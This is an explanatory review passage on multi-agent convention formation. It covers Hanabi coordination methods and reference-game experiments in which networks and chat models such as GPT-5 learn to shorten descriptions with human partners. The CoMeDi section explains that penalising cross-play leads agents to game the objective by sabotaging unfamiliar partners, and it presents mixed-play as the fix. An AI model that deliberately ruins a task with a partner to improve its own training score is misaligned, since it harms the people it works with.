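Hu and colleagues also ran a small test with people. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, keeping the points already scored if they lost all three lives. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

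### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes codes that depend on interchangeable labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) also removes every inference an agent would draw from its partner's past choices, so the agent learns only the literal content of a hint.

The method does this by treating past and future actions differently. When the agent infers what its partner's earlier actions reveal, it assumes that the partner chose them at random. When it plans ahead, it assumes that both players will act sensibly from now on. A toy game shows why it needs both assumptions. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob cannot. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, with no effect on the reward; remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which lowers the reward by 5; or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess which pet it is, which adds 10 to the pair's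 reward if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for a reward of 0.5.

Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code. They earn 10 with their own copies, but half of the separate runs use the opposite code, and pairs that disagree lose 10. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so he learns nothing from it. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice plans for this Bob and compares 0.5 for using the light, 1 for ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 even if the two agents trained separately. An agent that expected its partner to act randomly in the future as well would expect to gain nothing by showing him the pet, and would end the game for 1.

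Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning has a single solution for a given assumption about past play, so in principle every training run reaches the same policy. The proof requires players to move in turn. If they move only once and at the same time, like the two drivers, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. A designer can avoid this by treating one player as moving first, but the choice of player may change the result.

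The method can also bring conventions back gradually. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, a level-3 agent interprets them as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. For example, a level-2 agent can infer that a partner who passes up an apparently good move probably has a reason. The table gives average Hanabi scores, counting a game as zero if the players lose all three lives.

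| Partner | Other-Play | Off-belief, level 1 | Off-belief, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, trained separately | 21.77 | 20.85 | 23.76 |
| An Other-Play agent that hints mostly by rank | 22.81 | 10.83 | 14.46 |
| An agent trained to hint by colour | 4.05 | 13.21 | 21.78 |
| An imitation of recorded human players | 8.55 | 13.56 | 16.76 |

Two players can score nearly 21 in Hanabi with almost no conventions, as the level-1 result shows. The Other-Play agents worked well with one another largely because their separate runs had all come to signal by rank, but they did badly with a partner that signalled by colour.

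### CoMeDi

Preparing an agent for many conventions requires varied partners, but how to measure variety is not obvious. Two chefs, for example, can take different routes round a kitchen while dividing the work in the same way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) measures variety by cross-play, which is how well two policies score when paired with each other. Policies that score well together count as versions of the same convention, even if their movements look different, while policies that score badly together count as separate conventions that an agent needs to know.

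Their method, CoMeDi, builds up a collection one policy at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. Each later one is trained to increase

self-play reward − α × cross-play reward + β × mixed-play reward

where the cross-play partner is whichever earlier policy it works with best, and α and β are weights. In a test game, two players each made three moves, left or right, without seeing the other's. Two incompatible conventions earned points. Random players would hit on one of them a quarter of the time and on the other once in 64 games. A method that rewarded different-looking moves nearly always found the easy convention twice. With the cross-play penalty, the second policy consistently found the hard one. Sarkar and colleagues note that off-belief learning would settle on the easy one too, which serves its purpose of making separate runs agree but leaves the agent unprepared for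 a partner who uses the other.

Penalising cross-play reward encourages sabotage, because a policy can lower its cross-play score without adopting a new convention. It only has to detect an unfamiliar partner and then ruin the game. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, a chef might start by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of the chef would pick the plate up, so if the partner leaves it there, the chef stops working. Two policies that cook in exactly the same way can therefore get a low score together.

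Mixed-play remedies this. Until a random moment in each practice game, each player's moves come at random from either the new policy or the earlier one, and rewards do not count. After that, both players follow the new policy and rewards count in full. The abandoned plate no longer shows that the partner is a stranger, because it could just as well be left over from the first phase. A chef that stops working would therefore lose reward.

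Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in a game where two players on a short line try to land on the same spot and lose heavily by stepping off the end. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16 per cent of cross-play games. When β, the weight on mixed-play, was 0.25 or more, no player did. At β = 0.5 the new policy also earned the maximum score in self-play. At β = 1 it got a perfect score with the earlier policy in 24 per cent of games, so the two policies were no longer very different. Mixed-play also fails if players can repeat a secret signal throughout the game without penalty, because they can then identify each other again after the switch.

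For the test with people, the researchers trained one agent by self-play while also having it imitate eight CoMeDi policies. In each of two kitchens, 25 paid participants recruited online played two 40-second rounds of Overcooked with each of four agents. The chefs easily block each other in the Coordination Ring and have less to coordinate in the Cramped Room.

| Agent | Average score, Coordination Ring | Average score, Cramped Room |
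|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| Trained on policies with different-looking moves | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25 in the Coordination Ring, slightly below the average with CoMeDi. This comparison is weaker than those between agents because these people were a separate group of eight who played in person and had already practised with all the agents.

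It is unclear whether knowing many conventions explains the result. Sarkar and colleagues used a classifier to match situations from the Coordination Ring games to the eight policies. Of 5,000 situations, 2,349 clearly fitted one policy, and half of those fitted the policy trained by self-play alone. Twenty of the 25 participants followed that policy more than any other, yet the self-play agent scored lowest with people in that kitchen. No participant kept to one convention throughout, so much of CoMeDi's advantage may come from coping with departures from a convention. However, the CoMeDi agent has no memory and can break a pattern that it and its partner have already established, which one participant complained about.

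### ConventionPlay

The CoMeDi policies are fixed, so an agent trained with them learns only to follow. The ConventionPlay agents of Sriraman and colleagues also learn to lead.

The researchers begin by training 30 or 40 agents through self-play from different random starting points, and then have every agent play with every other. The average scores form a cross-play matrix. Here is an invented one for four agents:

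| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A and B work well together, and so do C and D, but C and D earn a smaller reward. With 40 agents the groups are harder to see, so the researchers tried two ways of finding them automatically.

Agents that follow the same convention should succeed and fail with the same partners, so the clustering method compares their rows. With the scores divided by 10, the squared differences between two rows add up to 0.04 for A and B, and 2.12 for A and C. The method converts a total d into a similarity of e^(−d), which gives 0.96 for A and B and 0.12 for A and C. It then splits the agents where the similarities are weak, which separates A and B from C and D.

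Factorisation instead looks for a short description that reproduces the matrix. It gives each convention a value and each agent a degree of membership in each convention. The predicted score for a pair is the product of the first agent's membership, the convention's value and the second agent's membership, summed over conventions. If A and B belong fully to a convention worth 9.5, and C and D to one worth 5.5, the squared errors over the 16 cells add up to 6. Grouping A with C and B with D gives at least 326, a much worse fit. Factorisation assumes that any two followers of a convention are compatible, which fails when a convention gives the players different roles, such as cooking and delivering. For both methods, the researchers set the number of conventions using their knowledge of the task.

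They next train a set of followers, each of which practises with agents from at least two of the conventions but never all. The final agent then trains with both the fixed agents and the followers. It isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to find out by acting.

In an invented game of 20 rounds, an agent's partner is using a convention worth 3 points a round and may also be able to use one worth 6. If the agent follows the partner's convention from the start, it collects 60 points. If it first tries the better convention for three rounds, it scores nothing in those rounds, but then collects 17 × 6 = 102 points if the partner can switch, or 17 × 3 = 51 if the partner cannot and the agent adopts the partner's convention. Trying the better convention gives a higher average score if the chance that the partner can switch is above 9/51, or about 18 per cent.

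The trained agents behaved much like this. In a 20-round matching game with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, ConventionPlay held out for three to six rounds before adopting that convention, while most other methods adopted it within three. The other two tasks were meeting at one of six landmarks and the manufacturing task, which had five ways of building an object.

Sriraman and colleagues compared ConventionPlay with five existing methods. The table includes two of these, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners at various stages of their own training. Scores are percentages of the highest reward in each task when every convention has a different value. Many partners could not follow the best convention, so even a perfect agent would score below 100.

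| Task | Partners | Fictitious Co-Play | CoMeDi | ConventionPlay (clustering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | fixed | 37.4 | 29.0 | 36.6 |
| Matching game | adaptive | 24.0 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | fixed | 56.5 | 16.6 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | adaptive | 53.7 | 21.0 | 66.1 |
| Manufacturing | fixed | 38.9 | 16.8 | 44.7 |
| Manufacturing | adaptive | 14.5 | 8.9 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay had trained with partners like the adaptive ones in this table, but it also beat both of these methods in all three tasks with hand-programmed partners. In the matching game, its lead over Fictitious Co-Play was only about two points. No people took part in these simulations.

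The method also assumes that an unknown partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions. In one experiment, Sriraman and colleagues rebalanced a training population in which some conventions were rare, and scores rose by up to 40 per cent. But they had deliberately spread their test partners evenly over the conventions. Of the 25 Overcooked participants, 20 mostly followed the same convention. With people like that, an agent trained with equal weighting would do much of its training with partners it will seldom meet.

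### Conventions that come from shared history

Sriraman and colleagues object that Other-Play is unrealistic for people, who often settle on conventions because of their circumstances and past dealings, even when symmetry singles out another option. Two friends who have always pulled the leftmost lever earn 1 every time and have no reason to switch to the lever that pays 0.9. A newcomer could not predict their choice from the payoffs.

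Fukushima and Puphal compared off-belief agents playing Hanabi with human players from the online community that teaches its own conventions for the game. In one of these conventions, the finesse, a player gives a hint about one card to signal that the partner should play a different card. They found 193 cases in which a person played a card that had received no hints, just after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. Plays straight after a colour hint about another card made up 2.64 per cent of human plays and 0.28 per cent of plays by level-5 off-belief agents.

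On the most common convention, however, people and the agents were almost identical. When they immediately played a card that a colour hint had just pointed out, people failed 40.9 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, and the agents 40.3 points less often. Building up from literal meaning was therefore enough to produce the convention that a colour hint marks a playable card, but it did not produce the finesse, which the community teaches.

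Defenders of Other-Play can answer that it was never meant for partners with a shared history. Hu and colleagues define their problem as one where the players have no common labels or past experience, and they acknowledge that the familiar meeting places in Schelling's New York question work only because people share a context. When partners do have a history, a designer can collect records of the group's behaviour or have someone state the convention in words, as in a method called instructRL. On this view, avoiding arbitrary conventions is a policy for strangers and a safe starting point with other partners.

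This answer is sound but limited, because few people who meet a machine on a road or at a card table are strangers in this sense. It also doesn't explain how both sides come to use the same learning rule. Hu and colleagues ask which rule separate designers should agree on, and their proof that Other-Play is the best choice applies when both sides use it. Two companies could agree to do so, but a pedestrian has no such agreement with either of them.

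### From artificial partners to people

Hu and colleagues treat cross-play between separate runs as an easy first test, because an agent that fails with its own method's other runs is unlikely to succeed with people. In their own experiment, however, a high cross-play score did not guarantee a high score with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with the board game club. The Other-Play agent came from a group that averaged 22.07 among themselves. The two cross-play figures, which come from different sets of partners, differ by about one point, but the two agents' averages with people differed by more than six.

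Agents that play well with partners trained by the same method can play poorly with agents trained by another. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play on a written description of the game instead of the usual string of bits. Separately trained copies scored about 23.7 points together, almost the same as each scored with itself. With level-4 off-belief agents, which score about 24 among themselves, they scored only 10 to 11. The off-belief agents scored between 2 and 7 with Other-Play agents, although Hu and colleagues had reported 14.46 for such a pairing. The result therefore depends heavily on which agents a researcher chooses as partners.

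Artificial partners also change their behaviour in fewer ways than people do. Hu and colleagues note that people adapt to one another and introduce new conventions during a game, which off-belief learning does not capture. ConventionPlay's adaptive partners switch only between conventions they already know. A high score with them therefore does not show how the agent would respond to a person who invents a new convention halfway through a game.

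## Experiments with machines that learn a partner's wording

People often invent conventions during a conversation. *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a nurse who visits a bedridden patient at home. The first time the patient needs a medicine, they have to explain what it is for, what the bottle looks like and which room it is in. After a week, the patient asks for the "back meds" and the nurse fetches the right bottle.

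Researchers use reference games to study how machines learn a partner's wording. In these games, one player describes a picture so that another can pick it out from several. In a repeated reference game, the same pictures come up several times, so the players can settle on names for them.

### How people's descriptions shorten

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One partner described the figures in order, and the other arranged their own set to match. They could talk as much as they liked, and they played six rounds.

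In the first round, one student described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the third round this had become "the person ice skating, with two arms", and by the sixth it was "the ice skater". On average, the describers used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained the shortening as a way of saving joint effort. One person offers a description, the other accepts, questions or amends it, and once both have accepted it, they can rely on it later. Practice alone would not explain the pattern, because Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that descriptions shortened much less when the listener could not reply. Elimination explains only part of the shortening. In the first round, each description was on average 4.6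 words shorter than the one before, since fewer figures remained to confuse it with. By the sixth round the difference was only 0.4 words, which suggests that the names no longer depended much on which figures were left, although an eight-word description also has less room to shorten.

In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) repeated the experiment online with 83 pairs who typed their messages. Different pairs settled on different names for the same figure, and each pair tended to keep its own. The names therefore meet Lewis's requirement that a convention have alternatives. Describers shortened a description less if their partner had just picked the wrong figure.

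### Inferring how one partner uses words

Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues treated learning a partner's wording as a problem of inference. An agent starts with the language that most speakers share, and revises its expectations about one partner as evidence comes in. In symbols,

P(θi | Di, Θ) ∝ P(Di | θi) P(θi | Θ)

where θi is the way partner i uses language, Di is the record of interactions with that partner, and Θ is the background knowledge that applies to everyone. The formula multiplies how well each possible way of using language predicts the record by how plausible it was beforehand.

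Suppose a patient has a navy bottle of painkillers and a turquoise bottle of vitamins. The nurse thinks that 30 per cent of patients would usually mean the navy bottle by "the blue one", and 70 per cent the turquoise. Patients of the first kind use the phrase for the navy bottle nine times in ten, and those of the second kind one time in ten. This patient asks for the blue one and turns out to want the navy bottle. Since 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, the nurse should now be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent, sure that the patient is of the first kind. If the same thing happens again, this rises to 97 per cent. The nurse starts again at 30 per cent with the next patient.

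A neural network cannot list every way of using English, so the researchers approximated the inference. They began with a network trained on a large public collection of captioned photographs, which gives a probability to any caption of any image. The network searches for a likely caption when it is the speaker, and picks the image for which the partner's message is most likely when it is the listener.

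The network's original weights, the numbers that determine its output, represent Θ, and a copy that changes during the game represents θi. After each trial, when the network has both the message and the correct image, the method adjusts the copy slightly six times. Taking logarithms turns the product in the formula into a sum, so each adjustment can increase some terms that measure fit with the partner and reduce a penalty for departing from the background language.

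### What each part of the method prevents

For a message u, a correct image o and a set of images C, each adjustment increases

log P(u | o) + 0.1 × log P(o | u, C) − 0.5 × KL penalty + 0.3 × rehearsal

The first term, the utterance loss, trains the network to assign a higher probability to the partner's message as a description of the correct image. Without it, the network would keep assigning high probability to the captions it learned in training.

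The second term, the contrastive loss, helps the network distinguish images that look alike. Suppose the message is "black cat", and the network gives it a probability of 0.02 for each of four cat photographs. Doubling all four probabilities improves the utterance term, but the network, as listener, still has only a 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 25 per cent chance of choosing correctly. Doubling the probability for the correct photograph and halving it for the others raises that chance to 0.04 ÷ 0.07, or 57 per cent. The contrastive term rewards the second change. In simulations without it, the network did worse as a listener, and as a speaker it often came to use the same one-word name for several images.

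The KL penalty limits catastrophic forgetting, in which a few trials with one partner can distort what the network has learned about everything else. At each adjustment, the method samples 50 images from the whole collection and measures how far the network's word predictions for them have moved from the original ones. If the original network expected "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with 0.2, and the adjusted one expects each with 0.5, the penalty for that word is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the predictions have not changed, the penalty is zero. After adapting to one set of images, the listener lost 10 per cent of its accuracy on unseen sets without the penalty and 2 per cent with it.

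Rehearsal stops the latest message from displacing earlier ones. Each adjustment includes a sample of previous trials, starting with the captions that the network produced for the images. Removing rehearsal also made the listener do worse, though by less than removing the contrastive term.

The last part of the method helps the network connect short names with the longer descriptions they came from. If the listener understands "two men are sitting on a bench", ordinary training mainly makes that whole sentence more likely. It also makes fragments such as "two men are" somewhat more likely, but nobody would use those as names. The method therefore uses a grammatical parser to find the message's noun phrases, here "two men" and "a bench", and trains the network on those as well.

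The appendices to *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* describe a test in which the network was the speaker and 53 people were the listeners. The network adjusted its weights only when a person chose the correct image. In one game, it began with "a living room filled with lots of furniture" and soon settled on "living room". In simulations without the extra noun phrases, its messages did not get shorter. A simple penalty on length shortened them, but only by cutting words off the end, which reduced the same description to "a living".

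### The tests with people

To make the game hard for the listener, Hawkins and colleagues grouped photographs by visual features and combined each selected photograph with its three nearest neighbours. Each game had 24 trials, split into six rounds in which each of the four images was the target once.

Fifty-four pairs of people played first. They chose correctly almost every time, and their messages grew shorter. The researchers then had another 57 people describe images to the adaptive listener, after telling them that their partner was an artificial agent learning how they talk. The listener's accuracy rose from 37 to 93 per cent over the game, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

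The improvement could have come from people gradually finding wordings that the original network already understood, rather than from the network learning. To check this, the researchers fed the recorded messages to a copy of the network whose weights never changed. If people had been finding such wordings, the copy's accuracy should have improved too, but it stayed slightly above chance throughout. The few people who changed their descriptions drastically also did worse than those who kept to the same ones.

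However, the unchanging copy never played with anyone. The recorded messages came from people whose partner was visibly improving, so they had little reason to try other wordings. People who saw a listener repeat the same mistakes might have experimented more and found descriptions that worked. The comparison therefore shows that the network had to learn in order to understand these particular messages, but not how well people would have done with a partner that could not learn. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing that in live games.

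People did adapt in one respect, since they seem to have shortened their messages only once the listening agent's accuracy began to rise. Each side's behaviour thus depended on the other's, as in a convention. But the agent could only choose images, so all the wording came from the person. People may also have been more consistent because they knew the agent was learning how they talked.

### Models that do not shorten on their own

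A large language model can adapt without changing its weights, because the whole conversation so far is part of its input. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested whether five models that accept images adapt this way, using the image sets and recorded messages of the 54 human pairs. The models were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, IDEFICS and LLaVa. When a model was the speaker, GPT-4 was the listener.

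Given only the rules of the game, none of the models shortened their messages. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones as the game went on, while IDEFICS and LLaVa mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly explicit instructions. When they asked the models to give no more information than the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages somewhat. When they told the models to make each message shorter, Gemini also shortened its messages, but all three kept changing their wording.

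To measure this, Hua and Artzi counted the words a speaker added or substituted since last describing the same image, ignoring dropped words and adjusting for message length. Shortening "black cat on log" to "black cat" adds no new words, but switching to "dark kitten" adds two and makes the listener work out the reference again. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude resembled human speakers only after the researchers gave them a further instruction to reuse words from earlier messages and to stop changing a message once it could not be shortened, which more or less spelled out the behaviour the researchers were looking for.

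The models did better as listeners. When the images appeared only once, with fixed labels, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100 per cent accuracy by the end of the game, although they could have done so by linking messages to labels without considering the images. In a more informative test, without any history, GPT-4 understood 87.5 per cent of the human pairs' messages from the first round and 83.8 per cent of those from the last, so most of the short names were clear even to an outsider. Some of what the captioning network learned during the 2020 games may likewise have been ordinary English rather than one person's usage, since the original network was only slightly better than chance with similar images.

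Newer models also stay wordy unless explicitly told to shorten their messages. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, had two copies of the same model match pictures of baskets over five rounds. When the prompt asked them to be concise but informative, GPT-5.2 used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 used 710, and both shortened their messages only modestly over the game. Machine speakers had been similarly long-winded in an earlier study that included pairs of one person and one machine. In the 2026 study, a prompt that explicitly told the models to shorten their messages cut the totals by 63 and 76 per cent. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the output format, so this instruction may not account for the whole difference.

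A model may use the same words as its partner without having adapted to that partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared how much wording real partners shared with how much was shared by speakers from different pairs who were describing the same tangram at a similar stage of the game. People shared more words with their own partners than with speakers from other pairs. GPT-5 agents shared nearly all their words in both cases, with no detectable difference, so their agreement did not depend on a particular pair's history together.

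Hua and Artzi suggested that models fail to shorten their messages because they do not perceive the effort that communication takes. Unlike people, a model has no reason to save words unless its training supplies one. Two methods published in 2025 addressed this problem, one by training models on examples of people being brief and the other by penalizing longer messages during training.

### Training on human conversations

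*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, August 2025) took its examples from 2,000 television scripts. A program that links phrases referring to the same thing found places where a character uses a longer phrase for something and someone later uses a shorter one. In one script, "the Seattle Christmas parade" later becomes "the parade".

The researchers turned each example into a pair of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. In 11,106 pairs, the model had to refer to something already mentioned, and the preferred continuation used the shorter phrase. In another 10,135 pairs, it had to refer to something new to the conversation, and the preferred continuation used the full phrase. The second group teaches the model not to use a short name before its partner can know what it means.

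They trained two models, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8b, in two stages. First, each model learned to insert a marker before a phrase for something already mentioned, while a penalty kept its other word predictions close to the original ones. The second stage used the pairs to minimise

−σ(r(preferred)) + σ(r(rejected))

where r = 0.1 × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model), and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If training has made a continuation more likely, r is positive. The loss therefore falls when the preferred continuation becomes more likely and when the rejected one becomes less likely. A more common method looks only at the gap between the two, and can end up making both less likely when they differ by a single phrase.

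The main test was a reference game with words instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four related household items, such as a dustpan or a laundry basket, without using any of the words in their names. GPT-4o-mini was the listener. Over six rounds, Gemma's average message shrank by 26 per cent, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14 per cent, from 48.4 to 41.6. Accuracy improved at the same time. The training data contained no reference games, so the models had learned from television dialogue to shorten their messages.

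In a second test, the models completed 481 replies from recorded conversations about public services, each at a point where a person had shortened an earlier phrase. GPT-4o judged which of two replies referred to things more concisely. The trained Gemma won 121 comparisons against the original model, lost 45 and tied most of the rest.

People served mainly as a standard of comparison in this research. Two hundred played the word game as speakers, without knowing that their listener was GPT-4o, and by the end their messages averaged 17.3 characters. This average excludes the 35.5 per cent of participants whose wording kept changing. Hua and colleagues think these participants misread the instructions as requiring new descriptions, but excluding them makes people's behaviour look more uniform than it was. No human listener was paired with the trained models in either test, so the results do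 not show whether people would find the shorter messages easier to understand.

### Training on success and message cost

The models trained on television scripts imitate people who save effort, but they have no effort of their own to save. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (October 2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues built a penalty into the training and used no examples of people shortening their descriptions. A speaker and a listener, both based on Gemma-3-12B, played 500 simulated games with photographs, and another pair played 400 with tangrams. Each game had four images and 20 trials.

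In each trial the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener made a guess from each. The preferred description was the shortest one that led to a correct guess. The researchers paired it with each rejected description, meaning any that was longer or led to a wrong guess. Suppose the four were "kite" (wrong), "red kite, beach" (right), "a red kite flying over a sandy beach" (right) and "two people on a beach" (wrong). "Red kite, beach" would be preferred to each of the other three. Training then made preferred descriptions more likely relative to rejected ones, up to a set margin that limits how far the speaker can drift from the original model.

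This rule compares only descriptions from the same trial, so it does not require the speaker to use fewer words than last time. Descriptions get shorter because of the history of the game. In the first round, a very short description will often fail, so the rule favors a longer one. By the fourth round, the rule may favor the short one because the listener understands it from earlier trials.

The researchers recruited 65 people to test the speakers with the photographs and 60 to test them with the tangrams. Each person played one game with this speaker and one with a speaker trained differently. The table shows how results with this speaker changed over a game.

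| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Success | up by about 15% | up by 27% |
| Listeners' responses, by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

The speaker also reused its earlier words, as people do when they settle on a name. By the end of the game, listeners responded faster to it than to a speaker trained only on success. But with photographs, they expressed no clear preference for it over the other speakers.

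Training on only one of the two goals did not work. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 per cent over the game. A speaker trained on shortness alone kept its messages short, but with photographs a simulated listener understood them at close to chance level. The speakers started from the same model and differed in the rule for choosing preferred descriptions, so this is good evidence that including length in that rule causes the shortening in these models. Merely telling a model that length has a cost seems to have much less effect, since the messages of untrained models hardly became shorter when Hua and colleagues told them that every token, or piece of a word, had a cost.

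The result does not prove that people shorten their messages for the same reason, and some people do not shorten them at all. Nine of the 30 human speakers who described photographs, and six of the 12 who described tangrams, kept introducing new words. Listeners took longer to respond to these speakers.

The roles were also reversed from the main 2020 experiment. The people in these games could only click on images, so the speaker supplied the names and the people learned them. The speaker could tell from their choices whether a description had worked, but it never had to adopt a word that a person proposed. It is also unclear how many of the names were specific to one pair, because Vaduguru and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not compare real partners with mismatched ones. A stranger might have understood many of the shorter descriptions just as well.

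### What the 2025 methods dropped

The central feature of the 2020 design was that it changed the network's weights during the conversation. Both 2025 methods instead change the weights only in advance, and the model then adapts by using the transcript in its input.

| Part of the 2020 method | Hua and colleagues | Vaduguru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates after each trial | dropped | dropped |
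| Utterance loss on the partner's messages | replaced by pairs from scripts | replaced by pairs from simulated games |
| Contrastive loss | dropped | replaced by the simulated listener's guesses |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | kept, in advance training only | kept, in advance training only |
| Rehearsal of earlier trials | replaced by the transcript | replaced by the transcript |
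| Noun phrases from a parser | replaced by linked phrases in scripts | dropped |

Keeping the weights fixed prevents one partner's habits from damaging the model's language for everyone else. The advance training could still do damage, but Hua and colleagues found that Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8 on a broad test of ability scored out of 100.

The disadvantage is that a name lasts only as long as the conversation that established it remains in the input. A game of 20 or 24 trials fits easily, but Vaduguru and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex interactions may not. The 2020 approach stores what it learns in the weights, so in principle an agent could keep a separate set of weights for each partner. Related models also revise the shared starting point as the agent interacts with more people, which extends the method from one partner to a population.

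## Experiments pairing people with ordinary chat models

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired people with GPT-5, a general chat model from OpenAI, without training it further. The partners took turns describing and choosing. The adaptive listener of 2020 and the trained speaker of 2025 had special training, and each kept to one role when it played with people.

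Each pair worked with one grid of ten tangrams for 50 turns. On each turn, the director described a marked figure in a single message, and the matcher picked a figure from the grid. Both then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles. The turns formed five blocks, and each figure came up once per block. Pairs consisted of two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one person and one copy of GPT-5. The 109 people who finished were undergraduates, and the researchers did not tell them what kind of partner they had. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus some rules about the format of its replies.

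### Accuracy, length and word overlap

Accuracy is the share of turns on which the matcher picks the right figure, and length is the number of words in a description. Word overlap compares a description with the pair's description of the same figure in the previous block. It is the number of different words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. Here is an invented example:

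| Block | Description | Words in both | Words in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ice skater, two arms raised | | | |
| 2 | ice skater, arms raised | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | ice skater | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | ice skater | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

This pair does well throughout, but its overlap dips in block 3 because dropping words lowers the score. A pair that repeats a 50-word description exactly scores 1 every time, so high overlap indicates consistency but not efficiency.

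The results, from the first block to the last, were as follows:

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | about 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout, about twice the human figure by the end |
| One person, one GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end | about 0.23 to 0.30 |

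Mixed pairs improved, but they finished less accurate than two people were at the start.

The machine pairs began at 56 per cent and reached 86 per cent by the second block. Jones and colleagues argue that, given this rise, the two copies must have built up shared descriptions during the game. That seems right, but doing so may be easy for a model, which can look back at the exact text of every earlier description and the figure it referred to. If the director repeats a description almost word for word, the matcher can look up the answer without seeing the figure as the director does. The wording also need not be specific to the pair, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 agents shared nearly as many words with agents they had never met as with their own partners. Pairing two copies of GPT-5 is a form of self-play, and here too success with a copy did not carry over to a different partner.

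People and machines also described the figures differently. A geometric description lists shapes, such as a diamond above a large triangle, while an analogical one compares the figure to something familiar, such as a dancer. The researchers used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the messages. Between two people, 68 per cent of messages were analogical and 12 per cent geometric. Between two machines, 5 per cent were analogical, 38 per cent geometric and 57 per cent a mixture. Pairs of one person and one machine fell in between, with 24 per cent analogical.

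In many mixed games, the person proposed a short name and GPT-5 did not adopt it. Between people, a description that works normally becomes a precedent. Jones and colleagues tested for this by checking whether directors stayed closer to the last description of a figure when it had led to a correct choice. People did so with either kind of partner, and GPT-5 did so with another copy of itself. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, it did not reuse successful descriptions significantly more than failed ones.

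### A prompt for short, humanlike descriptions

In a second experiment, 142 participants played with a person, with GPT-5 as before, or with GPT-5 under a new prompt with instructions to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. One description began as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes and limbs, and ended as "leaping dancer" alone.

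With the prompt, messages in these mixed pairs were no longer than those between two people, and 53 per cent of the mixed pairs' messages were analogical. GPT-5 also began to reuse successful descriptions more than failed ones. But the rise in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and accuracy stayed far below that of human pairs. Word overlap also stayed below the human level.

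Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were accurate, consistent and brief. But the researchers had developed the prompt by trial and error on games between copies, so it was bound to suit such games. They did not tune it on games with people, which might have narrowed the gap further.

### Why mixed pairs fall behind

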